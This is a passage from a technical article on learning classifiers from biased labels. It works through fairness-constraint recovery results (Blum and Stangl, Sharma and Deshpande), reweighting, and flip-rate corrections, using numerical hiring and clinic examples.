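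The August 2026 study *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* used these estimates for 1,429 patients, along with data on 1,068 patients whom doctors had seen either recover or fail to recover. It trained neural networks on the observed outcomes and added an adjustable penalty for predictions that differed from the experts' average estimate for the other 1,429 patients.

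| Model | AUC, observed outcomes | Brier score, observed outcomes | Average distance from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The three models have similar AUCs, but their predictions for patients with unseen outcomes differ widely, and the models closest to the experts do poorly on patients with observed outcomes. Since 68% of the patients with observed outcomes recovered, predicting 68% for all of them would score 0.218, better than either model that used the experts.

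The data are not enough to tell which model is right about the other patients. The first model may greatly overestimate their chances of recovery, because it was trained on people whom doctors had kept treating. The last may reproduce the experts' pessimism. A hospital could learn more by delaying the withdrawal of treatment for some of the patients on whom experts disagree, though this would burden families and intensive-care units. It would also need to record more about the patients. Elmer and colleagues did not collect race or ethnicity, because the hospital recorded them unreliably, so they could not check whether doctors stopped treatment sooner for some groups than for others.

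## Fairness constraints as a way to recover the true classifier

Several of the medical methods needed a number from outside the hospital's records, such as the national prevalence of breast cancer. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study a correction that doesn't. The learner trains on the biased labels but may choose only among classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity, meaning that true positive rates are the same in every group. Blum and Stangl prove that when the labels are biased, this constraint can lead to the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels, even though it normally reduces accuracy by ruling out some classifiers.

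The method is designed to find a yes-or-no classifier, not to estimate the true function q(x, a). This is easier because the most accurate classifier depends only on whether each person's q is above or below one half.

### A model of biased hiring records

Suppose a company wants to predict from job applications who is suitable for a job. Each applicant belongs to group A or group B, and r is the share of applicants in group B (a single number, unlike the function r(x, a) in earlier sections). Each group has a best rule, the one that makes the fewest errors on the true labels. The classifier may use group membership, and the two groups' best rules may differ. If they were the same, the company could learn the rule from group A alone.

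Blum and Stangl assume that the best rule accepts the same share p of each group and is wrong about any applicant with the same probability δ, regardless of group or features. This probability, which they write as η, is below one half. Every applicant is therefore either strong, and suitable with probability 1 − δ, or weak, and suitable with probability δ. Both groups have the same base rate, p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ.

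Group A's records are correct. Group B's go wrong in up to three ways:

- A suitable member of B stays in the file with probability βp. Some may have taken other jobs, for instance.
- An unsuitable member of B stays in the file with probability βn.
- A biased manager records each remaining suitable member of B as unsuitable with probability ν.

None of these probabilities depends on the applicant's features. Blum and Stangl prove that, with unlimited data, the constrained learner finds the best rule for both groups if

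r[δβn − (1 − δ)βp(1 − 2ν)] < (1 − r)(1 − 2δ), and

r[δβp(1 − 2ν) − (1 − δ)βn] < (1 − r)(1 − 2δ).

The first inequality holds when the best rule makes fewer errors on the biased file than rejecting everyone would, and the second when it makes fewer than accepting everyone would. In each, the left side is proportional to the number of these errors that the blanket rule would avoid in group B, and the right side to the number it would add in group A. If B is at most a quarter of applicants and δ is below one third, both inequalities hold no matter how many of B's records are missing or wrong, unless all of them are.

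### An example with half the suitable applicants mislabelled

Let r and δ both be 1/4, let ν be 1/2, and suppose no records are missing. The table shows 1,600 applicants, half of them strong.

| | Applicants | Truly suitable | Recorded as suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong | 600 | 450 | 450 |
| Group A, weak | 600 | 150 | 150 |
| Group B, strong | 200 | 150 | 75 |
| Group B, weak | 200 | 50 | 25 |

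Ordinary training produces a classifier that predicts the more common recorded label for each kind of applicant. Even among B's strong applicants, only 75 of 200 have a positive label, so the classifier rejects all of B.

| Rule | Errors on recorded labels | Errors on true labels | Recorded true positive rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept strong A, reject all of B | 400 | 500 | 75% and 0% |
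| Accept strong applicants in both groups | 450 | 400 | 75% and 75% |
| Reject everyone | 700 | 800 | 0% and 0% |
| Accept everyone | 900 | 800 | 100% and 100% |

Equal opportunity excludes the first rule. Of the remaining rules, accepting the strong applicants in both groups makes the fewest errors on the recorded labels, so the constrained learner chooses it. It is also the best rule on the true labels.

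### Why the constraint works

The best rule satisfies the constraint because, as in the clinic example, overlooking positives at random does not change its true positive rate. The rate also stays the same if suitable applicants are missing from the data at random.

Blum and Stangl then eliminate the other rules that satisfy the constraint. For example, a rule might accept 120 of B's weak applicants and reject 40 of its strong ones. If each set includes 15 people recorded as suitable, reversing both decisions leaves the recorded true positive rate unchanged and removes 80 recorded errors. After all such swaps, the remaining alternatives either reject some strong applicants or accept some weak ones, in the same proportion in both groups. Their recorded errors change linearly with that proportion, so the minimum must be at the best rule, at rejecting everyone or at accepting everyone.

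The choice among these three depends on the size of group A. In the example, rejecting everyone would produce 50 fewer recorded errors in group B than the best rule, but 300 more in group A.

### When the constraint fails

If no records are missing, the second inequality always holds and the first simplifies to

ν < (1 − 2δ) / (2r(1 − δ)).

Ordinary training finds B's best rule only if ν is below (1 − 2δ) / (2(1 − δ)). The constraint therefore multiplies the tolerable flip rate by 1/r. In the example, ordinary training fails once the manager mislabels more than a third of B's suitable applicants, while constrained training works at any rate below 100%.

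The advantage is smaller when B is a large group, and both limits are low when the features predict poorly. With r = 0.6 and δ = 0.4, the limits are 17% for ordinary training and 28% for the constrained learner. If the manager mislabels 90% of B's suitable applicants with these values, then out of 1,000 applicants, half of them strong, the best rule makes 454 errors on the recorded labels and rejecting everyone makes 230. Rejecting everyone also satisfies equal opportunity, because both groups' true positive rates are zero, so the constrained learner rejects every applicant.

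The constrained learner does worse than ordinary training, which would still accept A's strong applicants. It makes 500 errors on the true labels, compared with 460 for ordinary training and 400 for the best rule. The constraint harms group A here without helping anyone in group B.

### Equalized odds and reweighting

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. Blum and Stangl show that if the only bias is that suitable members of B are missing, the constrained learner succeeds under the same condition as before. But with mislabelling, the suitable people whom the manager overlooked count as unsuitable. In the example with 1,600 applicants, the best rule accepts 150 of A's 600 recorded unsuitable applicants (25%) and 125 of B's 300 (42%), so equalized odds rules it out.

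Blum and Stangl's own counterexample has δ = 0, so the best rule makes no mistakes. In group A, its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0%. No rule can achieve both rates on group B's records if the manager has mislabelled anyone. The stricter criterion therefore fails here, even though the best rule is perfectly fair on the true labels.

Reweighting is an alternative that uses no constraint. The learner gives B's recorded positives extra weight until their share matches group A's, then trains as usual. Jiang and Nachum use a more elaborate form of reweighting. In the example, half of A and a quarter of B have positive labels, so each positive label in B gets a weight of 3. B's strong applicants then have 225 weighted positives against 125 negatives, and its weak applicants have 75 against 175, so the learner accepts the strong applicants and rejects the weak ones.

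If mislabelling is the only problem, reweighting works for every ν below 1, including the case where equal opportunity failed. The weight in that case is 19, so B's strong applicants have 342 weighted positives and 282 negatives, while its weak applicants have 228 weighted positives and 288 negatives.

Reweighting can fail when some records are missing and others are mislabeled. Suppose δ = 0 and a quarter of each group is suitable, so that 200 of B's 800 applicants are. Two thirds of B's unsuitable applicants are missing from the file, and the manager mislabels half of the suitable ones. The file then has 100 positives and 300 negatives from group B. The share of positives is the same as in group A, so reweighting changes nothing. B's suitable applicants have 100 labels of each kind, so accepting them does not lower the learner's error on the file. If the manager mislabels 60% and four fifths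 of the unsuitable applicants are missing, the shares still match, but the learner now rejects all of B. Equal opportunity finds the best rule in the first case, and also in the second if B makes up no more than five sixths of applicants.

### Ranking survives, but levels do not

Blum and Stangl's proof is specific to their model. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, take a more general approach, starting from how the bias changes each applicant's probability of a positive label. For a member of B with true probability q, the recorded probability is

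(1 − ν)q / (q + c(1 − q)), where c = βn/βp.

The next table applies this formula to three kinds of bias.

| True probability | Half of suitable applicants mislabelled | Two thirds of suitable applicants missing | Half of suitable applicants mislabelled and half of unsuitable ones missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8% | 17% |
| 40% | 20% | 18% | 29% |
| 60% | 30% | 33% | 38% |
| 80% | 40% | 57% | 44% |

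The recorded probabilities are wrong in every column, but they always rise with the true ones. Missing records therefore preserve the ranking within a group, as flipping labels at a constant rate does. Sharma and Deshpande show that a change in a group's base rate also preserves the ranking if each class's features keep the same distribution, as in label shift. In all these cases, the recorded probability has the form (Pq + Q)/(Rq + S), where q is the true probability.

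Because the ranking is unchanged, only the cut-off can be wrong. The most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity applies one cut-off to each group's recorded probabilities, which is equivalent to applying some cut-off to the true probabilities. In Blum and Stangl's model, nobody's true probability lies between δ and 1 − δ, so every cut-off in that gap gives the same decisions as the correct cut-off of one half. The constraint therefore only has to put both groups' cut-offs in the gap. Sharma and Deshpande prove that this happens if and only if the two inequalities hold.

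Real probabilities rarely leave such a gap. Suppose they vary smoothly and have the same distribution in both groups, and that mislabelling is the only bias. Equal opportunity then forces both groups to have the same cut-off t on the true probability. A share r of the applicants at the cut-off belong to B, and the manager has mislabelled a share ν of the suitable ones among them, so a share t(1 − rν) of everyone at the cut-off has a positive label. The learner makes the fewest recorded errors when that share is one half, so

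t = 1 / (2(1 − rν)).

With r = 1/4 and ν = 1/2, the cut-off is 57% in both groups. That is much better than ordinary training, which would use the correct cut-off of 50% for group A and reject all of B. But the constrained learner wrongly rejects everyone whose probability is between 50% and 57%, including members of group A whom ordinary training would have accepted. In Blum and Stangl's example, the same cut-off does no harm because all applicants have a probability of either 25% or 75%.

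### Extensions to other populations

Sharma and Deshpande extend the result in three directions. In the first, the best rule's chance of error can vary from applicant to applicant, up to δ (Massart noise). The same two inequalities then suffice for recovery, provided that the best rule satisfies equal opportunity. Sharma and Deshpande infer that it does because the groups have equal base rates and equal shares of strong applicants, but those conditions are not enough. Suppose half of each group is strong, and the best rule is wrong about 10% of A and 20% of B. Half of each group is then suitable, but the rule's true positive rate is 90% in A and 80% in B, so it violates equal opportunity. A company is likely to have this problem if its application form predicts performance less well for one group.

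The second extension allows any distribution of probabilities but compares the constrained learner with a classifier that may abstain. If abstaining incurs a loss of δ and a mistake incurs a loss of 1, the best such classifier abstains whenever q is between δ and 1 − δ. Sharma and Deshpande conclude that if this classifier satisfies equal opportunity and the same inequalities hold, the constrained learner makes the same decisions as the classifier whenever the classifier doesn't abstain. If probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and δ is 1/4, this guarantee excludes half of all applicants. One step of the proof also assumes, as in the original model, that nobody is in the range where the classifier abstains. The result can fail if one group has many more people in that range than the other.

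The third extension covers learners restricted to some class of rules, such as linear ones. The best rule in the class must satisfy equal opportunity and be ε-robust, meaning that it remains the best after any order-preserving distortion of the probabilities by up to ε. If no records are missing, the conditions reduce to rν ≤ ε. With ε = 0.05 and B a fifth of applicants, the learner can tolerate a manager who mislabels up to a quarter of B's suitable applicants. This version covers the most realistic cases, but a company can't calculate ε without knowing the true probabilities.

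### Is demographic parity really inadequate?

Blum and Stangl reject demographic parity, which requires the classifier to accept equal shares of both groups. In their counterexample, δ = 0, half of each group is suitable, and half of B's suitable applicants are missing from the data. If B originally had 400 applicants, 200 unsuitable and 100 suitable ones remain. The best rule accepts a third of B's remaining applicants and half of A's, so it violates demographic parity.

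They are too pessimistic when they say that demographic parity has similar limitations if the manager mislabels people. Mislabelling removes nobody from the file, and Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) prove in *How to be fair?* that label bias of this kind leaves the distribution of features and groups unchanged. In the example with 1,600 applicants, the best rule therefore still accepts half of each group, and a learner constrained by demographic parity finds it.

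Sharma and Deshpande give a separate theorem for demographic parity. If no records are missing, its conditions reduce to the same limit on ν as for equal opportunity, so the two constraints work equally well. The theorem is also stated for missing records, but there it conflicts with Blum and Stangl's counterexample, which satisfies the theorem's inequalities even though the best rule violates demographic parity on the biased file. The error seems to come from a step in the proof that assumes missing records don't change the share of B that a rule accepts. In general, that is true only if suitable and unsuitable applicants go missing at the same rate. A company that still has a list of everyone who applied could avoid the problem by checking demographic parity on that list, since the check needs no labels.

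### When the groups really differ

With the same recorded data, the constrained learner returns the same rule whether the manager was biased or accurate. Suppose the manager in the first example recorded everyone correctly, so that only 100 of B's 400 applicants are suitable. The learner still accepts B's strong applicants, although each has only a 37.5% chance of being suitable. It makes 450 errors on the true labels, while ordinary training makes 400.

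Recovery therefore depends on the assumption that the groups have equal base rates. This is a form of the "we're all equal" axiom, which can also be used to find the flip rate if no records are missing, as in the clinic example. Blum and Stangl accept that the assumption may be unrealistic in some settings. In its defence, they cite offences that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates.

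If the groups differ and the manager is also biased, the constraint can make the classifier less accurate. Suppose that only a quarter of B's 400 applicants are strong, compared with half of A's 1,200, and that the manager again mislabels half of B's suitable applicants. With δ = 1/4, the best rule has a true positive rate of 75% in A and 50% in B. To equalise these rates while minimising errors on the recorded labels, the constrained learner rejects 200 of A's 600 strong applicants. It has the right rule for B but makes 500 errors on the true labels, while ordinary training rejects all of B and makes 450.

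In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) simulated two groups with unequal base rates, outcome noise of δ = 0.4, and 40% of the minority's positives missing, using equalized odds as the constraint. When the best rule accepted 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, the constrained model agreed with it on only 42% of the minority, which is worse than tossing a coin. The damage depends on how noisy the outcome is. With no noise (δ = 0), the best rule has a true positive rate of 100% in both groups whatever their base rates, so equal opportunity does not exclude it.

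An analyst can sometimes rule out a combination of assumptions by checking it against the file. Favier and colleagues derive properties that biased data must have under each pairing of a fairness assumption with a type of bias. For example, if the base rates are equal and the manager has overlooked half of B's suitable applicants at random, no kind of applicant in B can have a recorded probability of being suitable above 50%, because the true probability would exceed 100%. Passing such a check does not confirm the assumptions, since an accurate manager could have produced the file in the first example.

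### When errors depend on the features

Blum and Stangl also assume that the manager is equally likely to overlook any suitable member of B. Suppose instead that half of B's strong applicants went to well-known universities. The manager recognises every suitable person among them but none of the suitable people among the other strong applicants, and still overlooks half of B's suitable weak applicants. B still has 75 positive labels among the strong applicants and 25 among the weak, as in the first example.

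Both ordinary training and the constrained learner now accept the 100 strong applicants from well-known universities and reject everyone else in B. The recorded true positive rate is 75% in both groups, so the rule passes an audit of equal opportunity. The true rate in B is only 37.5%, because the rule accepts 75 of the group's 200 suitable applicants. The constraint doesn't help because the bias has changed the ranking within B. An eighth of the weak applicants have positive labels, but none of the strong applicants from other universities do, so the weak applicants rank higher.

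The consistency check would catch this case, since 75% of the applicants from well-known universities have a positive label. It would miss a case where the manager overlooks 60% of the suitable people among B's strong applicants and 20% among its weak ones. The recorded probabilities are then 30% and 20%, which would also result if the manager overlooked half of the suitable people in both groups and the true probabilities were 60% and 40%. The best rule now has a recorded true positive rate of 60% in B, so the learner accepts 75 of B's weak applicants to match A's 75%. With demographic parity, the learner still finds the best rule, because the ranking within B is correct and the constraint doesn't use the labels.

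Existing statistical tests address a narrower question. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) introduces a test of whether label errors are equally common among cases that are truly positive and cases that are truly negative. The analyst must supply "anchor points", cases known to have about a one-half probability of being positive, which clinical experts might provide. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (2023) describes tests with the same requirement. A company that finds a difference between the two error rates still won't know whether the errors also depend on the applicants' features.

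Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, study the worst case, where an adversary corrupts a fraction α of the training data. Under demographic parity, a learner can keep its loss of accuracy proportional to α, which is the best possible even without a constraint. Under equal opportunity, the unavoidable loss can be proportional to √α. If α is 1%, √α is 10%, so a few carefully chosen errors can do much more harm under equal opportunity. The result shows how much Blum and Stangl's guarantee depends on the errors being random, although a biased manager is not an adversary.

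### Errors in group A, and small samples

Group A's labels may also be wrong because the manager overlooks some of its suitable applicants at random. The best rule still satisfies equal opportunity, but group A's labels do less to offset the errors in group B's. In the first example, the constrained learner would reject everybody if the manager overlooked 30% of A's suitable applicants as well as half of B's.

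When the labels instead favour A, the constrained learner treats B more harshly. Suppose the manager records a fifth of A's unsuitable applicants as suitable. Most of them are weak applicants whom the best rule rejects, so the rule's recorded true positive rate in A falls from 75% to 67%. The rate in B is still 75%, and the learner equalises the two by rejecting 22 of B's 200 strong applicants. The company can't tell from the file whether A's labels are too generous or B's are too strict.

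Finally, the theorem assumes unlimited data. Akpinar and colleagues tested how much data is enough in a simulation where the only bias was missing positives from the minority, a case where equalized odds should work. Their model had seven parameters, and the minority was a fifth of the population. On average, the constrained model agreed with the best rule on 84% of people when trained on 300 examples, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. With 3,000 examples, ordinary training still did better when 20% or fewer of the minority's positives were missing. The labels were very noisy (δ = 0.4), and cleaner ones would probably require less data.

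Collecting more applications judged by the same manager will not show a company whether the groups' base rates are equal. To find out, it needs true labels for some members of both groups, for example from trial hires chosen by lottery. With enough trial hires, it could also estimate how often the manager mislabels each group and correct for those errors directly, without assuming equal base rates.

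## Reweighting the data and correcting for known error rates

Blum and Stangl showed that a fairness constraint can lead a learner to the most accurate yes-or-no classifier, but the constraint does not recover the probabilities behind the decisions. A hospital that ranks patients by risk needs those probabilities, which the true function q(x, a) gives. To recover q from the recorded function r(x, a), an analyst has to assume a formula that links the two. Jiang and Nachum derive one from the assumption that a biased labeller stays as close to the truth as the bias allows. Other researchers start from known or estimated flip rates.

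### The smallest distortion of fair labels

Jiang and Nachum imagine a labeller who tries to be accurate but has a bias, perhaps an unconscious one, against some group. They assume that the true function satisfies a fairness criterion such as demographic parity, which here means that the average true probability is the same in every group. They also assume that, among all functions with the same amount of unfairness as the recorded one, the recorded function is the closest to the truth. They measure closeness by the KL divergence, which for a single person is

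r log(r/q) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − q)).

It is zero when r equals q and grows as they move apart.

Minimising the average divergence for a fixed amount of unfairness is a standard problem in calculus. Setting the derivative to zero at each x gives

log(r/(1 − r)) = log(q/(1 − q)) − λc,

where λ depends on how unfair the labels are and, for demographic parity, c depends only on the person's group. The quantity p/(1 − p) is the odds of a probability p, so this is equivalent to

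true odds = w × recorded odds, with w = e^(λc).

Everyone in a group has the same w. If w is 8/3, a person with a recorded probability of 20% has recorded odds of 1/4 and true odds of 2/3, or a true probability of 40%.

The assumption implies that the labels are distorted for both groups, because the smallest distortion that creates a gap between two groups lowers one and raises the other. Suppose the groups are equally large and everyone's true probability is 40%. If the labels show a gap of 20 percentage points, the formula implies that they put the favoured group at about 50% and the other at about 30%. An analyst who trusts the favoured group's labels needs a different assumption, which in practice she can make by having the algorithm adjust only the disadvantaged group.

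### From odds to weights

The correction changes how much each example counts in training and leaves the labels as they are. In a group with factor w, each recorded positive gets the weight w/(1 + w) and each recorded negative gets 1/(1 + w). If w is 8/3, the weights are 8/11 and 3/11. Among 100 people with a recorded probability of 20%, the 20 positives have 40% of the total weight, which matches the true probability. Most learning algorithms accept weights, so an analyst can keep her current one. Jiang and Nachum add that editing the labels instead might legally count as training on falsified data.

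Their first theorem is that training on the weighted examples is equivalent to training on the true labels with a changed distribution of features. In the example, people with a recorded probability of 40% have an average weight of 5/11, and those with 20% have 4/11, so the first group counts for relatively more in training. This is the kind of covariate shift described earlier. It does no harm to a model flexible enough to fit every kind of person, but a simple model may fit the heavily weighted people at the expense of the rest.

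A second theorem covers flexible models. If the true and recorded functions are smooth and the analyst has the right value of λ, the learned function converges to the true one as the data grow, but the guaranteed rate is slow. With D features, halving the error bound takes 2^(4 + 2D) times as much data, or about 17 million times as much for ten features. Jiang and Nachum also give a version that depends on the number of dimensions the data actually occupy, which may be much smaller than D.

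As nobody knows λ, the algorithm searches for it. For demographic parity, the steps are:

1. Train a classifier with equal weights.
2. Compare its average prediction for the protected group with its average for everyone.
3. If the group's average is lower, raise the group's λ in proportion to the gap. If it is higher, lower λ.
4. Recompute the weights, using w = e^λ for members of the group, and retrain.
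5. Repeat from step 2. Jiang and Nachum used 100 rounds.

In the earlier hiring example, a manager mislabels half of group B's suitable applicants, so B's strong applicants have a 37.5% probability of being recorded as suitable and its weak ones 12.5%. If the analyst adjusts only B, the search stops at w ≈ 3.4, when B's average prediction reaches group A's 50%. The corrected probabilities are 67% and 33%, while the true ones are 75% and 25%. The classifier makes the right decisions at a cut-off of one half, but its probabilities are wrong because the manager's mislabelling does not change the odds by the same factor for strong and weak applicants.

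For equal opportunity, the unfairness depends on the true labels, so the algorithm uses the recorded labels instead. It also treats w as constant within each group, which is only an approximation in this case.

### Does reweighting recover the truth?

Jiang and Nachum compared their method with two other fairness corrections and ordinary training on five standard data sets, including COMPAS and the Adult census data. Their method had the smallest fairness violation in 15 of the 20 combinations of data set and fairness criterion. But they scored every method on the recorded labels. On COMPAS with demographic parity, their method raised the error rate from 31.5% to 35.4%. If the recorded labels are biased, this rise could mean either that the method recovered the truth or that it made the predictions worse. *ABCFair* (2024) used a data set with both biased and unbiased labels and found that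 the methods that looked better on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

One of Jiang and Nachum's experiments does use true labels. They took MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". Their method classified 97.0% of test images correctly, compared with 88.2% for ordinary training and 97.9% for training on the true labels. They helped the algorithm by giving it the true proportion of 2s, which is 10%. The bias was also mild in that the most common label for each digit remained correct. For example, an image of a 7 still had an 80% chance of being labelled "7". A flexible learner with enough data would therefore classify these images correctly without any correction.

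Anchlia and Choi (2023), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias*, ran a harder test on synthetic data in which the true labels were known and the errors depended on group.

| Training method | Accuracy on true labels | Gap in equalized odds on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 72.1% | 0.21 |
| Recorded labels, no correction | 60.6% | 0.51 |
| Recorded labels, Jiang and Nachum's weights | 60.2% | 0.06 |
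| Labels inferred by Anchlia and Choi's model | 72.0% | 0.23 |

Reweighting made the classifier much fairer but no more accurate. Many classifiers can satisfy the same fairness criterion, so satisfying it does not mean the algorithm has found the true function. Anchlia and Choi's own model did nearly as well as one trained on the true labels. It assumes that the true label is independent of the group and that labelling errors depend only on the group and the true label. These assumptions suit data with group-dependent errors.

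### Correcting with flip rates

If an analyst knows a group's flip rates, she doesn't have to assume that the true labels are fair. Solving the earlier formula r = α + (1 − α − β)q, in which α is the flip rate for true negatives and β the one for true positives, gives

q = (r − α) / (1 − α − β).

If α is 10% and β is 30% in some group, a recorded probability of 40% corresponds to a true probability of 50%. An analyst who only needs to make decisions can keep the recorded probabilities and move the cut-off from 50% to (1 + α − β)/2, which is 40% in this group.

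Many learners minimise a loss instead of estimating probabilities. For them, earlier work on noisy labels provides a corrected loss. Let L₁ be the loss of a prediction if the true label is 1, and L₀ the loss if it is 0. The learner uses

- for a recorded positive: [(1 − α)L₁ − βL₀] / (1 − α − β)
- for a recorded negative: [(1 − β)L₀ − αL₁] / (1 − α − β).

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label. In the hiring example, α is 0 and β is one half for group B. If the original loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the corrected loss for a recorded positive is −1 if accepted and 2 if rejected. For a recorded negative, it is 1 if accepted and 0 if rejected. B's 200 strong applicants include 75 recorded positives and 125 recorded negatives, so the total corrected loss is −75 + 125 = 50 for accepting them all and 2 × 75 = 150 for rejecting them all. These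 totals equal the true numbers of errors, since 150 of the 200 are suitable.

However, dividing by 1 − α − β enlarges any sampling error in r. If the two flip rates add up to 90%, the sampling error becomes ten times as large, and the analyst needs about 100 times as much data for the same precision.

### Fairness constraints when the errors differ by group

The corrected loss fixes the accuracy objective, but biased labels also distort fairness constraints, which a learner may have to satisfy too. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) study both problems in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*. They prove that a constraint on recorded labels can make a classifier useless. Suppose two groups are identical, but one has accurate labels and the other has symmetric errors (α = β). If the classifier can't use group membership, it can satisfy equal opportunity on the recorded labels only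 by flagging actual positives and actual negatives at the same rate.

For example, suppose a rule flags 80% of truly positive people and 20% of truly negative people in both groups, and half of each group is truly positive. If 30% of the second group's labels are flipped in each direction, 30% of its recorded positives are really negative. Its recorded true positive rate is then 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%, compared with 80% in the first group. A constraint requiring equal recorded true positive rates would reject this rule, even though its actual rates are equal. Blum and Stangl's constraint worked because their biased manager never labeled a truly negative person positive.

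Wang and colleagues saw similar harm when they flipped 30% of women's labels in the Adult data and required equal true positive rates. Men's labels were unchanged, but accuracy for men fell from 80% to 73% and their false positive rate rose from 47% to 84%. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) shows that enforcing fairness on biased labels without accounting for the bias also miscalibrates the groups' scores with respect to the true labels.

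To repair the constraint, Wang and colleagues estimate each group's true positive rate as (1 − β) times the recorded true positive rate plus β times the recorded false positive rate. This formula does not fit the errors they assume. In the example above, the recorded rates are 62% and 38%, so the formula gives 55%, even further from the correct 80%. It adds the noise a second time instead of removing it. The formula would hold if, among people with the same recorded label, predictions were unrelated to true labels, but a useful classifier flags more of those who are truly positive. Anchlia and Choi also mention an implicit independence assumption in this approach. Under the stated errors, the correct formula is

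true positive rate = (share flagged and recorded positive − α × share flagged) / (share recorded positive − α),

which gives (31% − 15%)/(50% − 30%) = 80%.

The corrected loss does not rely on the faulty formula. Wang and colleagues tested the loss and the adjusted constraint together by adding errors to five data sets and scoring the results against the original labels. The table gives the largest gap between groups in true or false positive rates, followed by accuracy.

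| Data set | No correction | Corrected, flip rates known | Corrected, flip rates estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | 8.4 points, 76.1% | 1.5 points, 81.2% | 1.4 points, 76.0% |
| COMPAS, any arrest, four groups | 12.9 points, 53.7% | 0.9 points, 65.7% | 2.5 points, 58.8% |
| COMPAS, violent arrest, four groups | 7.2 points, 52.2% | 4.8 points, 53.1% | 7.8 points, 55.4% |
| German credit | 2.7 points, 70.5% | 11.8 points, 68.5% | 11.1 points, 71.5% |

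Correction usually helped, and it improved accuracy most when the flip rates were known. But it made fairness much worse on the German credit data, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the small sample of 1,000 people. The high flip rates probably contributed too. For men, they were 35% and 55%, so the correction multiplied sampling errors by ten.

Their second method, based on "peer loss", needs only the sum of a group's two flip rates. It rewards a classifier for matching each person's recorded label and penalises it for matching labels drawn at random from other members of the group. On the German data, this method's gap was 0 with the true flip rates, but its accuracy was 70.0%. About 70% of the people in that data set are good credit risks, so the classifier may have approved nearly everyone.

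### Where do the flip rates come from?

The most direct way to estimate flip rates is to look at people whose true label is nearly certain. If blood tests show that 100 members of a group have diabetes and the clinic's file lists 50 of them as diabetic, β is about one half. The share of healthy people whom the file lists as diabetic gives an estimate of α. With 100 people who have the disease, the estimate of β is accurate to within about ten percentage points, so if there are no false positives, a recorded probability of 20% could correspond to a true probability anywhere from 33% to 50%.

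Bias is harder to measure when it is systematic, because the obvious cases may be the ones the labeller gets right. Suppose a clinic records 90% of severe cases in a group and 40% of mild ones. An analyst who estimates β, the share of true cases that go unrecorded, from only the severe cases because she is certain of them will get 10%. For patients with mild symptoms, she will then correct a recorded probability of 20% to 22%, when the true probability is 50%.

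Expert review can avoid this problem if the experts check a random sample and can determine the correct labels. *GFLC* (2025) describes a medical method by Tjandra and Wiens in which a clinician checks the labels of a small subset of patients, for instance by reading their charts. Reading charts works when somebody forgot to enter a diagnosis. But if doctors never ordered the test, the chart may contain no sign of the disease, and the reviewer will repeat the error. When several people label the same item, an analyst can also try to estimate their error rates from their disagreements.

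When no outside information about the error rates is available, Wang and colleagues estimate them with a technique called confident learning. They train a model on the recorded labels and average its predicted probability of "positive" over the group's recorded positives. Anyone in the group whose predicted probability is above that average is presumed to be truly positive, and a similar threshold identifies the presumed negatives. The estimate of β is the share of presumed positives with a negative label, and the estimate of α is the share of presumed negatives with a positive label.

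In the clinic example from the start, the file lists 10% of group B's lower-risk half and 30% of its higher-risk half as ill. The thresholds are 25% for "positive" and 81% for "negative", so the method treats the whole higher-risk half as ill and the whole lower-risk half as healthy. It therefore estimates β at 70% and α at 10%. The true values are 50% and 0 in world 2, where the clinic missed half of all cases, and both are 0 in world 1, where the file is correct. In world 1, the corrected classifier flags all 500 people in the higher-risk half, although only 150 are ill, and makes 400 errors, whereas flagging nobody would produce 200.

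Confident learning treats ordinary uncertainty as labelling error. In the data, a person with a 30% risk of illness who stays healthy looks the same as an ill person whom the clinic missed. This may explain why accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0%, and the gap between groups grew from 0.5 to 3.5 points, when Wang and colleagues ran their method on the Adult data without adding any errors.

*Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) trains a separate model for each group and removes examples whose labels look wrong. A single model may learn mostly from the majority and miss errors in a minority's labels when the groups' data differ, as with hateful posts, which often take very different forms depending on the group they target. Separate models address that problem, but each must still distinguish label errors from uncertainty within its group.

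### Two corrections that agree about one person

Suppose an analyst learns that people in group B with a recorded probability of 20% have a true probability of 40%. She could conclude that the labeller overlooks half of all true positives, so q = 2r. Or she could apply Jiang and Nachum's assumption and multiply the odds by 8/3. Both corrections fit what she has learned, but they give different true probabilities for almost everyone else in the group.

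| Recorded probability | True probability, halving model | True probability, odds model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 23% |
| 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 30% | 60% | 53% |
| 40% | 80% | 64% |
| 50% | 100% | 73% |

If a hospital treats everyone with a risk above 70%, a patient with a recorded probability of 40% gets treatment under the halving model but not under the odds model.

As with the clinic's two worlds, we can't tell from the file which model is right unless somebody has a recorded probability above 50%, which would rule out the halving model. Even knowing the group's base rate would not be enough. Suppose half the group has a recorded probability of 20% and half has 40%, and a reliable survey shows that 60% of the group is truly positive. The halving model gives true probabilities of 40% and 80%, while the odds model with a factor of about 3.8 gives 48% and 72%. Both pairs average 60%, so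 both models fit the survey.

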